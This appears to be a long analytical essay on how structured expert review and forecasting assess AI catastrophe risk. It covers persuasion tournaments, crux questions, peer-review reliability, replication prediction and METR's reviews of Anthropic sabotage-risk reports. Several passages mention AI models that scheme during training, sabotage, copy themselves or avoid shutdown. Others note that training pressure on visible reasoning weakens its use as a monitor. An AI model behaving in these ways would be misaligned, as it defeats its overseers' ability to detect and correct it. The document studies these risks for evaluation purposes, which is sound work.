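The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and one subject, AI risk. It used a method it calls adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned expert 31.

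At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said arguments made during the project were not the reason they had changed their forecasts.

The concerned group cut its odds by a quarter and the sceptics raised theirs by a fifth. These changes are similar in size, although the concerned group accounted for almost all the movement in percentage points. The two groups had started more than 300-fold apart in odds, so neither change did much to close the gap.

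The institute doubts that the participants had simply misunderstood each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the first point in that group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. Lifland had said that something similar was missing from Carlsmith's six premises, so sceptical readers of these arguments may tend to overlook it.

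The two groups agreed on more than is apparent from their headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, the sceptics put the risk at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic thought this would happen in 2450.

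The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought first of what had happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Threat-model reports are arguments of this kind, so a reviewer who distrusts such arguments may give low probabilities however well the author defends each premise. One commenter suggested that the concerned group had to argue this way, since anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past.

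### Questions that would change a forecast

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups together, but they mostly failed. For the median pair of participants, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best questions would narrow the gap by about 1.2 points on average, or 5%.

To see when a crux can settle a disagreement, suppose two engineers disagree about a dam, and the town is about to inspect its gates for rust.

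| | Chance of rust | Collapse, if rusted | Collapse, if sound | Collapse overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Second engineer | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |

Resolving a crux brings people closer on average only if they expect different answers to it. If the right figure for rust is 30%, midway between the two engineers' estimates, the inspection will on average leave the first engineer with a 16% chance of collapse and the second with 4%, which shrinks the gap from 18 points to 12. But if both engineers put the chance of rust at 50%, and the second gives a 3% chance of collapse with rust and 1% without, the gap would be 27 points if the inspection finds rust and 9 if it doesn't. That averages 18, so the inspection is not expected to narrow the gap.

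Each engineer in the table also expects the inspection to move the other's estimate toward their own. The first thinks it will raise the second's estimate to 6% on average, and the second thinks it will lower the first's to 12%. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average, because an engineer who did would have reason to change it now.

The institute argued that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question whose answer would bring them much closer, since otherwise they would already disagree less. This is plausible but not always true. The engineers have such a question, because their estimates about rust differ fivefold and nobody has looked yet.

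One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics' probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave this finding only about a 1% chance. If we treat those medians as one person's answers, the probability after a negative result has to be

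(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 = 0.091%

so the sceptic would almost certainly fall by 0.009 points and has a 1% chance of rising by 0.9 points. The expected size of the change is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009 = 0.018 percentage points.

A question can therefore be worth watching even if a forecaster expects to learn very little from it, because one answer would be alarming. The concerned group would learn mostly from a negative result, which would mean that years of progress had not produced the abilities it feared.

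The institute used the same idea to rank questions in another project, *Conditional trees* (2024). Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds about AI risk, and drew 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 if the event did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much the answer to each question would be expected to move a forecast. The "tree" is the resulting diagram, in which each event branches into yes and no, with a forecast for each branch. For events due by 2030, the average question from the interviews was about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

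An organiser could use this method to decide what to ask reviewers of a threat-model report, but the results would depend heavily on who scores the questions. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Eight superforecasters might therefore give a low score to a question that would change a concerned expert's mind.

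### Stubbornness, or disagreement already counted?

When forecasts change little, people may be clinging to their opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) lean towards this explanation of the tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They would be puzzled that forecasts changed so little if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less puzzled if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of events proving them wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

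Carlsmith said he changed his own estimate only slightly because he had already allowed for disagreement. Small changes can also be a sign of skill. In a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics, the most accurate forecasters made frequent small changes, while weaker ones tended to confirm their first answer or make rare large revisions.

The tournament produced some evidence against this kinder reading. People can allow for others' views only if they know roughly what those views are, and Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk thought other people's long-range forecasts were higher than they were. These believers should therefore have learned of at least some of the disagreement during the tournament.

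Allowing for disagreement also doesn't explain why so much of it remains. If a sceptic and a worried expert each thought the other was an equally good judge, both would move towards the middle. When their forecasts stay more than a hundredfold apart, each must think the other is a much worse judge of this question, and at least one of them is wrong about that. Track records so far don't help much in deciding which. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on resolved questions had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-run risk.

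Reciprocal scoring can test the two explanations, because it has people write down what they expect others to say. People who have allowed for disagreement should change their forecasts when the others' answers surprise them, and hardly at all otherwise. Stubborn people won't change theirs in either case. The organiser of a structured review could run the same test by asking the author to predict the reviewers' median before seeing it.

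The blogger Scott Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, well above either group in the tournament, and lowered his estimate to 20–25% in response to the results. If he was averaging his own figure with the experts' 3%, he gave the experts about a third of the weight. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he was tempted to move further on the numbers alone, but decided against it because of McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments.

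### From forecasts to conclusions

A report's conclusion can depend on someone else's forecasts even if no reviewer has criticised it. The economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's results in a report on whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that it may also create dangerous technologies. His results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' forecasts or the experts'. Karger thought showing this dependence was the best use of the forecasts. Authors can be more confident in a conclusion that holds with both sets of forecasts, and they should tell readers when theirs doesn't.

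Two funders offered money for arguments that changed their minds about AI. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed mainly by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved its published probabilities far enough. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, lists the fund's estimate of the risk by 2070 as 5.8% and its lower prize threshold as 1.4%. The contest was a clean test of persuasion because the fund had committed to numbers in advance. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and nobody judged the entries.

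Open Philanthropy held its own contest in 2023 and gave $225,000 to six entries. One winner argued that deceptive alignment, the scheming during training that worried Carlsmith, is less than 1% likely by default. A judge who shared that worry and accepted the argument would have had to lower their estimate considerably. When it announced the winners, Open Philanthropy said that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and had sometimes liked an entry because it clearly stated a view they rejected. It does not seem to have published the judges' probabilities from before and after, so we know that the judges thought the winning essays were good, but not whether the essays changed their estimates.

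### A forecast that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected forecasts closer to what a decision-maker needs. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated that chance again assuming AI had reached certain abilities, and once more with certain safeguards in place.

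The median expert's figures were:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on the sale of DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material screen customers and orders. The forecasters' answers were similar to the experts', unlike in the tournament. Perhaps it helped that the question covered a single year, only a few years away, and a danger that both groups could picture.

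Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, five times the baseline, before any debate had taken place. For an epidemic of the minimum size, that increase is 1,200 expected deaths a year.

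The experts might not have given 1.5% if someone had asked them again that April. Some may have imagined that an AI model able to beat virologists on the test would also be able to do many other things that o3 could not. They might reasonably have decided that the test was easier than they had thought, or a worse guide to danger. A conditional forecast records what someone expected to think, and the condition may be met in a way they hadn't imagined. The record is still useful, because an expert who now wants to stay at 0.3% has to explain what has changed.

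The safeguard figures may be more useful to a government than the baseline. A minister who doubts that the risk is 1.25% can still see that the experts expected the measures to remove most of the increase. In the tournament, too, people agreed more about what to do than about how likely disaster was. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they divided $50 billion from scratch, in a survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded compared with the other risks. These allocations were all hypothetical.

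### Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. The decision depended on intelligence officials' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there, which ranged from 30% or 40% up to 95%, according to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Some of the lower estimates came from a team of reviewers who had not worked on the case and whose job was to look for weaknesses in it.

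Obama found the numbers confusing, and later said that they disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. He told his advisers to treat the odds as a coin toss, then ordered the raid, which found bin Laden.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president could have been given a single figure instead of the range without making his decision any worse. If half the evidence points to 40% and half to 80%, the chance of finding bin Laden is 60%, the same as if everyone had said 60%. They think a statement of confidence should instead describe how far the estimate might move if the agencies gathered more information. Waiting gives bin Laden time to leave, so the president has a reason to wait only if something like another month of surveillance could change the estimate.

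The sceptical review probably lowered the president's estimate but did not change what he did. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center and had pressed for the review, told him that even 40% was far better than anything they had had in ten years. If 40% was enough to justify the raid, disagreement over whether the probability was 40% or 95% could not affect the decision. We also cannot tell from the outcome whose estimate was best.

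The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, told a class published by Edge (2015) that American intelligence agencies had since begun attaching numerical ranges to their seven standard phrases for likelihood. The agencies were slower to use forecasts from crowds. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a study of why the agencies had not built these forecasts into their reports, even though they were accurate. Analysts had little to gain by taking part, since a bad forecast could embarrass them and people might forget a good one. The officials who read the reports also wanted reasons for a judgement, and would not act on a number without them.

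## Are judgements from structured procedures more accurate than those from ordinary review?

The crowd forecasts that American intelligence agencies left out of their reports had proved accurate, but nobody can yet show that a forecast about 2070 is accurate. The case for structured review therefore depends on how well structured procedures have performed elsewhere, and on whether they beat the ordinary review they would replace. Most of what researchers know about ordinary review comes from scientific journals. Journal peer review is more organised than ad hoc review because an editor chooses the reviewers, but the reviewers usually work separately, answer broad questions and give no probabilities.

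### What ordinary reviewers miss

Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many they find. In a study with the medical journal *BMJ*, researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three articles. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of the journal's reviewers assessed each article, and that on average they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the major errors. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. In an earlier test, from 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and *The Peer Review Process* reports that no reviewer found more than five. Reviewers also miss errors that were not planted, and *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they noticed only a fifth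 of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

An editor reads several reviews, which helps. If each reviewer had an independent 30% chance of noticing each error, three reviewers would together find

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

of the errors, or about six of the nine. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

Ordinary review is also unreliable because the verdict depends on who happens to be reviewing. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured this twice by giving a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 203, or 23% (*Has the Machine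 Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

Those figures look respectable until one works out what chance would produce. The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees that each accepted that share at random would disagree about

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

of them, so careful reading removed only about a third of the disagreement. About half of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected. They agreed even less about the very best work. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

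Some of the disputed papers were close calls, and counting those as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite verdicts. Agreement among three reviewers should therefore give a threat-model report's author little reassurance. Discussion within each committee did not bring the two much closer. The correlation between their average scores rose from 0.575 when the authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked.

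Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so consistent judgements aren't necessarily accurate. When committees disagree about a paper, it may not even be possible to say which is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and the co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

### A checklist against the usual process

Few studies compare ordinary review with a structured procedure on the same documents. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* did so with about 120 reports of randomised trials. It compared the journals' usual process with review by early-career scientists who were trained to use an online checklist of what such a report should contain. The early-career scientists were more accurate at spotting inadequate reporting.

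This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give reviewers common questions. But the two groups of reviewers differed in training and seniority as well as in the tool they used, so the study can't show how much the checklist contributed. Noticing that a report leaves something out is also easier than judging whether a long argument is sound. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports mixed results from other trials of ways to improve peer review. Most could not measure accuracy directly. Of the 22 randomised trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, only two used manuscripts with planted errors, and the other 20 used ordinary submissions, in which the number of errors was unknown.

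### Predicting which findings will replicate

The best evidence on the IDEA protocol comes from repliCATS, a project based at the University of Melbourne. Its groups estimate the probability that a published finding will replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question will get a statistically significant result in the same direction. Unlike most forecasts about AI, these estimates can be scored as soon as someone runs the new study.

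In the project's first test, in 2019, five groups of five people, mostly graduate students or early-career researchers in psychology, estimated the probability that each of 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for 21 of the 25 findings (84%), the participants' average probability was above 50% when the finding replicated or below 50% when it didn't.

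Participants also became more accurate after discussion. Of their 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. The average move towards the truth was 13 percentage points, and the average move away was 11. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so part of the gain may have come from reconsidering the question. Participants who gave a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate, so the range of a reviewer's reasons might help an organiser judge reviewers whose forecasts cannot yet be scored.

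The 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate another method would be on the same findings. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) compare it with the 61% to 86% that surveys and prediction markets achieved in earlier studies of other findings. They advise caution because most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers, and some may already have known the results, which were public.

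Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. Their IDEA groups judged 100 claims from preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. A separate team collected judgements on the same claims through a survey that rewarded good answers and a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. Other researchers then ran 29 replications large enough to be informative, and 19 succeeded.

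| Method | Correct on the 29 claims |
|---|---|
| Formula based on the original paper's p-value | 76% |
| Survey, five top-ranked forecasters | 76% |
| Survey, everyone | 72% |
| Prediction market | 69% |
| IDEA groups of beginners | 59% before discussion, 66% after |
| IDEA groups of experienced researchers | 69% before discussion, 64% after |

Predicting that every claim would replicate, without reading any of the papers, would also have scored 66%. The p-value alone, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, predicted replication better than either set of groups. Discussion made the beginners more accurate and seems to have made the experienced researchers less accurate. None of these gaps is large, since each claim is worth more than three percentage points, and the IDEA groups were not the same people as the survey respondents or the traders. Still,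 the table doesn't seem to favour structured discussion overall.

The largest comparison had a similar result. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and scored them against 37 replications. The markets and surveys were right 73% of the time and the IDEA groups 68%. Both methods scored 0.76 on another measure, the chance that a finding that replicated had received a higher probability than one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. IDEA groups can evidently tell stronger findings from weaker ones, but people who answer a survey without talking to each other can too.

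None of these experiments compared IDEA with ordinary peer review. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from the Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications. Its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that only 49% of 164 papers published in journals replicated. That is a poor record if peer review is supposed to filter out findings that won't replicate, but editors don't usually ask reviewers for a probability of replication, and a reviewer may recommend publishing an interesting result while doubting it.

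### Delphi groups and Cooke's weights

The Delphi method has generally been more accurate than unstructured groups, though much of the evidence is old. In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that met and talked freely in five studies, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. Compared with a simple average of judgements from people who never interacted, Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other structured procedures. This fits the repliCATS results, where all sensible ways of collecting separate judgements did about equally well.

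Researchers can check Cooke's method more directly, because its test questions have known answers. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reanalysed 33 studies that had used it. They set each expert's weight using 80% of the test questions and tried the weighted average on the rest. The weighted average beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. The gain came from narrower ranges, and the plain average was better calibrated. Someone reviewing a catastrophe estimate might well prefer the plain average, because a range that is too narrow could leave out the worst outcomes.

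In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), who include several of IDEA's developers, propose that journals use the IDEA protocol for peer review. Reviewers would answer a common set of questions about a paper's quality. This might not take more reviewers than journals already use, since the average paper in a survey of 142 journals received about 3.5 reviews and most structured elicitations use between three and seven experts. Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the benefits seen elsewhere carry over to peer review, and that scores can seem more precise than they are. They still want reviewers to give scores, because scores make it easier to see where people disagree.

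### From replications to catastrophes

Predicting whether a finding will replicate is easier than judging a threat-model report. About half of all findings replicate, so forecasters can start from a base rate, and the original paper contains numbers that help them predict. The persuasion tournament is closer in subject to threat-model reports. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts.

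Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
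| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On clean energy, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' error was larger. The experts may have expected more change than the superforecasters in every field, which would have made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. If so, the two groups' equal overall scores depend partly on how many questions the organisers asked about each subject.

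Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than the crude rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. This is decent evidence for pooling several reviewers' numbers, but not evidence about the effect of discussion, since an organiser can take a median of people who have never met.

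The AI questions resolved so far are mostly about what models can do, so they bear mainly on Carlsmith's first premise. Some questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are closer to his later premises. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it came, had an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet.

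Scoring will sometimes be difficult. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the company had already released them, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the government's willingness to intervene would so far get no credit for it.

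### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. They write that a probability can be justified by past cases or by a theory. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and they disagree widely. In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

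Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, owes a justification to the people who would have benefited from the release, and they could reasonably reject one that rests on a forecaster's hunch.

A good track record does not solve the problem, in their view, because ordinary scoring barely notices when someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows them too but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. With ε for that 1% floor, the exaggerator's Brier score on those events is worse by ε²/3 on average. Across all events the penalty is therefore

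ε × ε²/3 = 0.01³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck affects scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

That calculation assumes that the rare events are mixed in with ordinary ones. An organiser who suspects exaggeration could ask only about rare events. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the organiser has reason for suspicion, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. So a few hundred questions could catch a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Catching one who says one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 questions, which is too many to ask. And someone who passed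 the test on floods and bank failures might still exaggerate the risk from AI, so the objection about missing comparable cases still applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it or to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can claim, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

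A government can't avoid making a judgement by refusing to write it down. If a town would rebuild its dam at a 5% risk of collapse but decides to leave it alone, it is treating the risk as lower than 5%, even if nobody has given a figure.

Another reader pointed out that the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. There is no clear baseline in which they do nothing, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. An organiser can partly avoid this problem by asking for a probability with and without a particular measure, as the study of AI and epidemics did with its safeguards.

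Narayanan and Kapoor criticize less than their title may suggest. They don't object to forecasting catastrophe as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful to governments. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they praise the persuasion tournament for doing so. A structured review that publishes every reviewer's reasons would do this much better than a survey that reports an average.

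A reviewer's probabilities can also be useful without being accurate. Carlsmith could learn from the premise figures that David Wallace and the anonymous engineer had reached the same total for different reasons, even if both were badly wrong about the risk. But the figures have to be reasonably stable. Carlsmith's own estimate varied with his mood, so a gap between one reviewer's 3% and another's 6% may not reflect a real disagreement, though a gap as wide as the one between Wallace and the engineer on timelines almost certainly does.

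Accuracy matters much more when somebody uses the pooled probability in a cost-benefit calculation. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could justify drastic measures, so the decision may depend on whether the true figure is nearer 1% or 0.01%. There is no evidence from past use of structured procedures that they can reliably distinguish between those two figures for AI.

### Asking about the evidence as well

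Some of the trouble may come from asking for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four faces could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents your ignorance about the unseen faces.

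A reviewer's opinion then has three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Lohn converts these to a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N)

A reviewer who says 25% might have C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, which leaves nothing unknown, or C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, which leaves 99.6% unknown. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could in theory have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05% (C = 0.0005). The sceptics would reach their 0.1% with N at about 0.5, and the concerned group would reach 25% with N at 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't think this happened, since the groups' written arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

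The two extra questions seem worth adding to a review form. They would have suited the reviewer of Open Philanthropy's AGI report who wanted to distinguish a coin known to be fair from one nobody knows anything about. But a reviewer can convey much of the same information in ordinary probabilities by saying how far the estimate might move with more evidence, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommended to intelligence agencies.

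The arithmetic is harder to defend because, in the example with 99.6% ignorance, the formula gives a probability of 25% from almost no evidence. Dividing the unknown part evenly would give 50%, and an estimate based on how rarely new technologies threaten extinction would be near zero.

Pooling adds further choices. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is

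1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%

If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn admits that such rules can give paradoxical results and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities. The aim is to communicate uncertainty better, with greater accuracy as a bonus. But a minister told that the Belief was 0.1% and the Plausibility 99.7% would still have to decide what to do, and would probably ask how likely a catastrophe was.

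## How much does expert review achieve without probabilities?

Reviewers can correct a report's facts and expose weak arguments without saying how likely a catastrophe is. The best-documented examples are three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR published between October 2025 and May 2026. In all three, METR agreed with the company's overall rating but found significant problems with the argument for it.

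### What METR could see and publish

The first review was about sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave a small METR team the complete report, including passages it planned to withhold from the public, and a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received sample data from Anthropic's tests and questioned staff in writing and on calls. It asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that METR knew of every tool or setting that made the model more capable. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It did only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

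The checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of bad intentions. This check is less reliable if training has rewarded a model for how its reasoning looks. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Forecasters who saw only the published text could not have found this.

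For each major claim in a report, METR judges whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. It gives each objection one of three labels:

- **Minor:** very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- **Significant:** adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion.
- **Critical:** likely to affect the key conclusion.

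None of the objections in the three published reviews is labelled "critical". The labels are easy to understand, but readers can't add them up. Five independent flaws might each be labelled only "significant", because none would change the conclusion by itself. But if each doubled the odds of a catastrophe, together they would multiply the odds by 32, enough to turn 0.1% into about 3%. METR should account for this in its overall verdict, but readers can't check whether it does.

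METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic looked over each review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing in 2025. In 2026 it also had a general right to veto publication. METR attributes this right to the process still being a pilot and hopes to remove it. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR reworded one minor objection in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR made no such changes in the May review.

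METR could have used probabilities to tell readers something about the evidence they weren't allowed to see. If it had given 0.5% after reading the public text and 0.2% after reading the private material, readers would have learned that the hidden evidence was reassuring, and roughly how much it mattered, without learning any secrets. METR said in March that the redacted passages had not influenced its conclusions much, which is helpful but less informative about the other private information it received.

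### What changed between versions

METR's March 2026 review covered sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its May review covered the danger that the same model could automate scientific research. METR published two versions of each review, one for the text it originally received and one for Anthropic's revised or expected text, with a list of the differences.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
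| Time from start to final draft | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Minor objections | Fell from 17 to 9 | 6 removed | 1 removed |
| Significant objections | Fell from 6 to 3 | 2 removed | 1 removed |
| Agreement with overall rating | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The October figures include some objections that METR added along the way, so Anthropic dealt with more than the difference suggests.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the objections that METR dropped in March. One significant objection was that Anthropic had argued as if dangerous goals would come mainly from one stage of training, when other stages could also produce them. Another was that Anthropic's report should explain more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably as claims that a test could prove wrong. Several of the minor objections were requests for the reasoning behind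 unsupported assertions.

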